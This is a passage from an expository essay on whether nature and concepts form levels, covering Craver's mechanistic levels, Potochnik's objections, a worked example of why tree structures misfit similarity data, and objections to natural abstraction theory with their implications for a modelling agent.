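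A dog might beg for food at six every evening because its stomach releases a hormone that increases hunger, its brain has learned what the sound of the cupboard means, and its owners get home from work at half past five. If their working hours change, the dog's hormone cycle may change as well. A description of the hormones alone would leave out something needed to predict the hormones' next state, and the same is true of the household. This looks like a thicket. However, James Griesemer suggests that thickets may partly reflect an early stage of research, and that scientists prune them into perspectives and sometimes into levels.

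### Levels inside one mechanism

Carl Craver defines levels locally. On his account, one activity is at a lower level than another if it is a component of the mechanism that produces the other. For example, an animal can find its way through a maze because its hippocampus, a region of the brain, forms a spatial map. The map depends on connections between cells that grow stronger with use, and this strengthening depends on molecules called NMDA receptors. These four levels apply only to spatial memory, and protein folding has a different set.

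Even within spatial memory, Craver's definition doesn't always determine whether two components are at the same level. For example, an NMDA receptor contains binding sites for the chemical glutamate, and a synaptic vesicle, a small sac that stores such chemicals, contains transport proteins. The definition can't be used to compare the levels of a binding site and a transport protein, because neither is part of the other and they don't belong directly to the same sub-mechanism.

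Craver accepts this. In *Parts and wholes*, he argues that the part-whole relation gives only a necessary condition for two things to be at the same level, which is that neither is part of the other. A whale and a transport protein in somebody's brain meet that condition. The sciences cannot supply the missing layers either. *Levels of sciences and theories* observes that one theory of spatial memory covers everything from memory systems to the flow of ions through a membrane.

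Craver and William Bechtel hold that causes act within a level, not from a whole to its own parts. When Hal plays tennis, his muscle cells use more glucose. They argue that nerve signals cause this, and that the cells' activity is part of playing tennis. Markus Eronen objects that if "the same level" has no general meaning, we can't say that causes normally act within one. His objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that a whole doesn't act on its own parts. That claim matters to an agent, because it can't change Hal's playing while holding everything in his muscles fixed.

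### Whales, yeast and sodium ions

Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, grant that wholes have parts. They deny that the same kinds of part make up the same kinds of whole everywhere, which a universal stack also requires. Blue whales and yeast are both organisms, but a whale has organs, tissues and cells, while a yeast cell has a membrane, a nucleus and mitochondria. The whale also contains gut bacteria, which are organisms themselves. An ecosystem contains both populations and individual molecules of waste.

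Some properties of a whole depend on more than its parts, and camouflage is one of Potochnik and McGill's examples. A pale moth that is hard to see on pale bark becomes easy to see when soot covers the bark, although nothing in the moth has changed. Whether the moth is camouflaged is therefore not a function of its cells, so nesting fails. An agent can restore nesting by adding the bark and the eyesight of local birds to the lower level, but then the variable describes a moth in its surroundings, which is not one of the usual levels.

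Potochnik's later essay develops the argument with a sodium ion, which can be part of an elephant or of a glass of salt water. If everything that makes up an elephant is one level below it, the ion is at the same level as the liver. If only similar things can share a level, animals without organs need a different stack from animals with them. Size and speed don't give a consistent ordering either. Larger things often change more slowly, but an agent can't rely on this. In an old water system, the solder in a single joint deforms over years, while the entire network collapses suddenly when it fails.

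Eronen makes a similar point about the parts of a cell. Lipid molecules make up the cell's outer membrane, but they also make up the outer membrane of a mitochondrion, which is part of the cell. Lipids are therefore two steps down from the cell by one route and three by the other.

Everything can still be given a numbered level. Atoms get rank 1, and every whole gets a rank one higher than its highest-ranked part. Molecules then get rank 2, membranes 3, mitochondria 4, cells that contain mitochondria 5, tissues 6 and organs 7. A whale gets rank 8, yeast gets 5, and a simple bacterium gets 4, the same as a mitochondrion. Such a numbering exists for any finite collection of parts and wholes, provided nothing is part of itself. The dispute is over whether knowing something's rank helps to predict anything else about it, and knowing only that it has rank 4 seems to help very little.

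Eronen and Daniel Brooks still defend levels as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that helps scientists decide which details to leave out and where to look next. Potochnik replies that scientists can study parts and wholes, or try a method from another field, without supposing that nature has levels. She does allow for "quasi-levels" that depend on the question. For example, chance largely determines how a species spreads over a few metres, while other species matter most at about a kilometre, habitat at tens to hundreds of kilometres, and climate across a continent. An agent that studies dispersal could treat these scales as levels, but it has no reason to expect the same boundaries for anything else.

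### Fifty mammals

The objections so far concern parts and wholes, but kinds need not form a single tree either, though they have been the easier case for natural latents. In *A Critique of Pure Hierarchy*, McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe examined people's average ratings of how well each of 85 properties applied to each of 50 mammals. A standard clustering method arranged the mammals in a plausible tree, with the weasel among small mammals such as the rat and the squirrel. The ratings made the weasel almost as similar to the fox and other predators, but the tree could not show this because it had only one place for the weasel.

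A smaller example shows why no tree can fit such data. We can describe a cat, a mouse, a hawk and a sparrow by five yes-or-no properties: fur, four legs, wings, feathers and being a predator. The distance between two animals is the number of properties on which they differ.

| Pair | Distance | Pair | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and hawk | 4 | Cat and sparrow | 5 |
| Mouse and sparrow | 4 | Mouse and hawk | 5 |
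| **Total** | **8** | **Total** | **10** |

In a tree with mammals on one side and birds on the other, the two paths in each column together cover every animal's own branch once and the central branch twice. The two columns' totals would therefore have to be equal, whatever the lengths of the branches. The closest fit makes all four distances 4.5, which removes any sign that cats resemble hawks. McClelland and colleagues state the general rule that only averages can pass between the two sides of a tree.

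They used singular value decomposition instead, which writes the table X as a sum of simpler tables:

X = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u places the animals along one dimension, the matching v lists the properties that go with it, and s measures the dimension's strength. A dimension can subdivide an earlier one or cut across it. The plain version was hard to interpret, so the researchers used a variant with only three properties per dimension. The first dimension separated aquatic animals from the rest, the second predators from prey, and the third large animals from small ones. Killer whales and blue whales are together on the first dimension but far apart on the second. The clustering tree had shown the aquatic dimension but mostly hidden the other two.

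The table records what people believe about mammals, so it is better evidence about human concepts than about the animals. The fourth dimension combined having hands, walking on two legs and living in trees. It picked out the primates but also gave fairly high scores to other animals that people associate with trees. Even so, the result weakens the idea that concepts of kinds form one tree. Ruthenis's sorting procedure can keep both "predator" and "mammal" without placing either above the other.

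### Objections to natural abstraction theory

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed natural abstraction theory in 2023 and found a gap between its claims about minds and its theorems. The theorems mostly described infinite limits, while real minds work with finite data. No one had proved the claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, which would mean that different minds pick from the same separate options. Every definition also depended on a prior choice of variables, which the theory didn't supply.

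Later work has answered some of these objections better than others. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds apply to finite systems, which largely answers the first objection, at least for a single set of variables. On discreteness, Eisenstat expects latents to match one to one when they are well separated, and the random walk shows how they can fail to match when they are not. The objection about variables is still open, and it is the most serious one for levels. Condensation still needs a given set of variables, although they don't have to be grouped in advance. In the six-atom animal, it finds the species only if it starts from the organs.

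A newer objection, from 2026, is that observers converge on the same concepts only if they observe the world at the same scale. Neural networks trained on photographs and networks trained on text develop similar representations, but people took the photographs and wrote the text, so the similarity may come from the human scale of the data. More data of the same sort would not resolve this, because every instrument responds only to a certain range of sizes and energies.

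Another argument for the objection comes from physics, where theories for different scales don't always join smoothly. Treating light as rays works for the shadow of a cup. But sunlight can form a bright curve inside the cup, and along that curve the ray theory predicts infinite brightness. The wave theory predicts a finite brightness and fine fringes, which rays alone can't describe.

Natural latents depend on scale, but the levels of two observers who work at different speeds can still nest, as in the room with a lamp. Scale becomes a problem for a hierarchy when the coarser summary is not a function of the finer one, or when the coarser summary's predictions fail, as they do along the bright curve. Scale dependence alone does not imply either problem, and how common they are is an empirical question. Scale dependence is a stronger objection to the hope that an AI trained on very different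 data would find the levels people use.

### What an agent can do with local levels

A defender of levels can give up the universal stack and keep a partial order, which leaves many pairs of descriptions unranked. Ruthenis's procedure and closed levels both produce partial orders. Potochnik herself grants that composition orders things into nests, and an agent may need nothing more. A vet treating a dog's infected wound uses a chain of descriptions from the antibiotic to the bacteria, the wound and the dog. Each step has to agree with the next, but the chain doesn't have to match the levels of a water system or an economy. The earlier results on how errors add also apply to one chain at a time.

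The first problem arises where two chains meet. The same antibiotic also kills bacteria in the dog's gut, which can upset its digestion. One chain predicts that the dog will get better, and the other that it will get diarrhoea. Each chain can be consistent by itself and still give the wrong answer about the dog as a whole. A stack has only one route from the drug to the dog, so checking each step is enough, but in a partial order the agent must also check that different routes lead to compatible results. If the chains overlap in a ring, as the machine's gears and modules do, even complete agreement on the shared variables is not enough.

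Without a common stack, an agent also can't use levels to transfer what it learns from one system to another. If all organisms had the same kinds of parts, evidence about how yeast responds when its parts are damaged would carry over to whales. Without that uniformity, the agent has to work out which parts of each new system correspond to parts it already knows. Communication is similarly difficult, because the instruction "describe this at the level of organisms" doesn't specify whether to mention the gut bacteria.

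The remaining difficulty is deciding when to use a more detailed model, which Demski and Garrabrant identified as a central part of multi-level modelling. In a stack, an agent whose prediction fails can move one level down. But if the dog stays ill, the vet could examine its blood chemistry, immune cells or gut bacteria, none of which is a finer version of the others. The order of levels doesn't determine which to try first, so the vet has to weigh the cost of each test against its chance of finding the cause.
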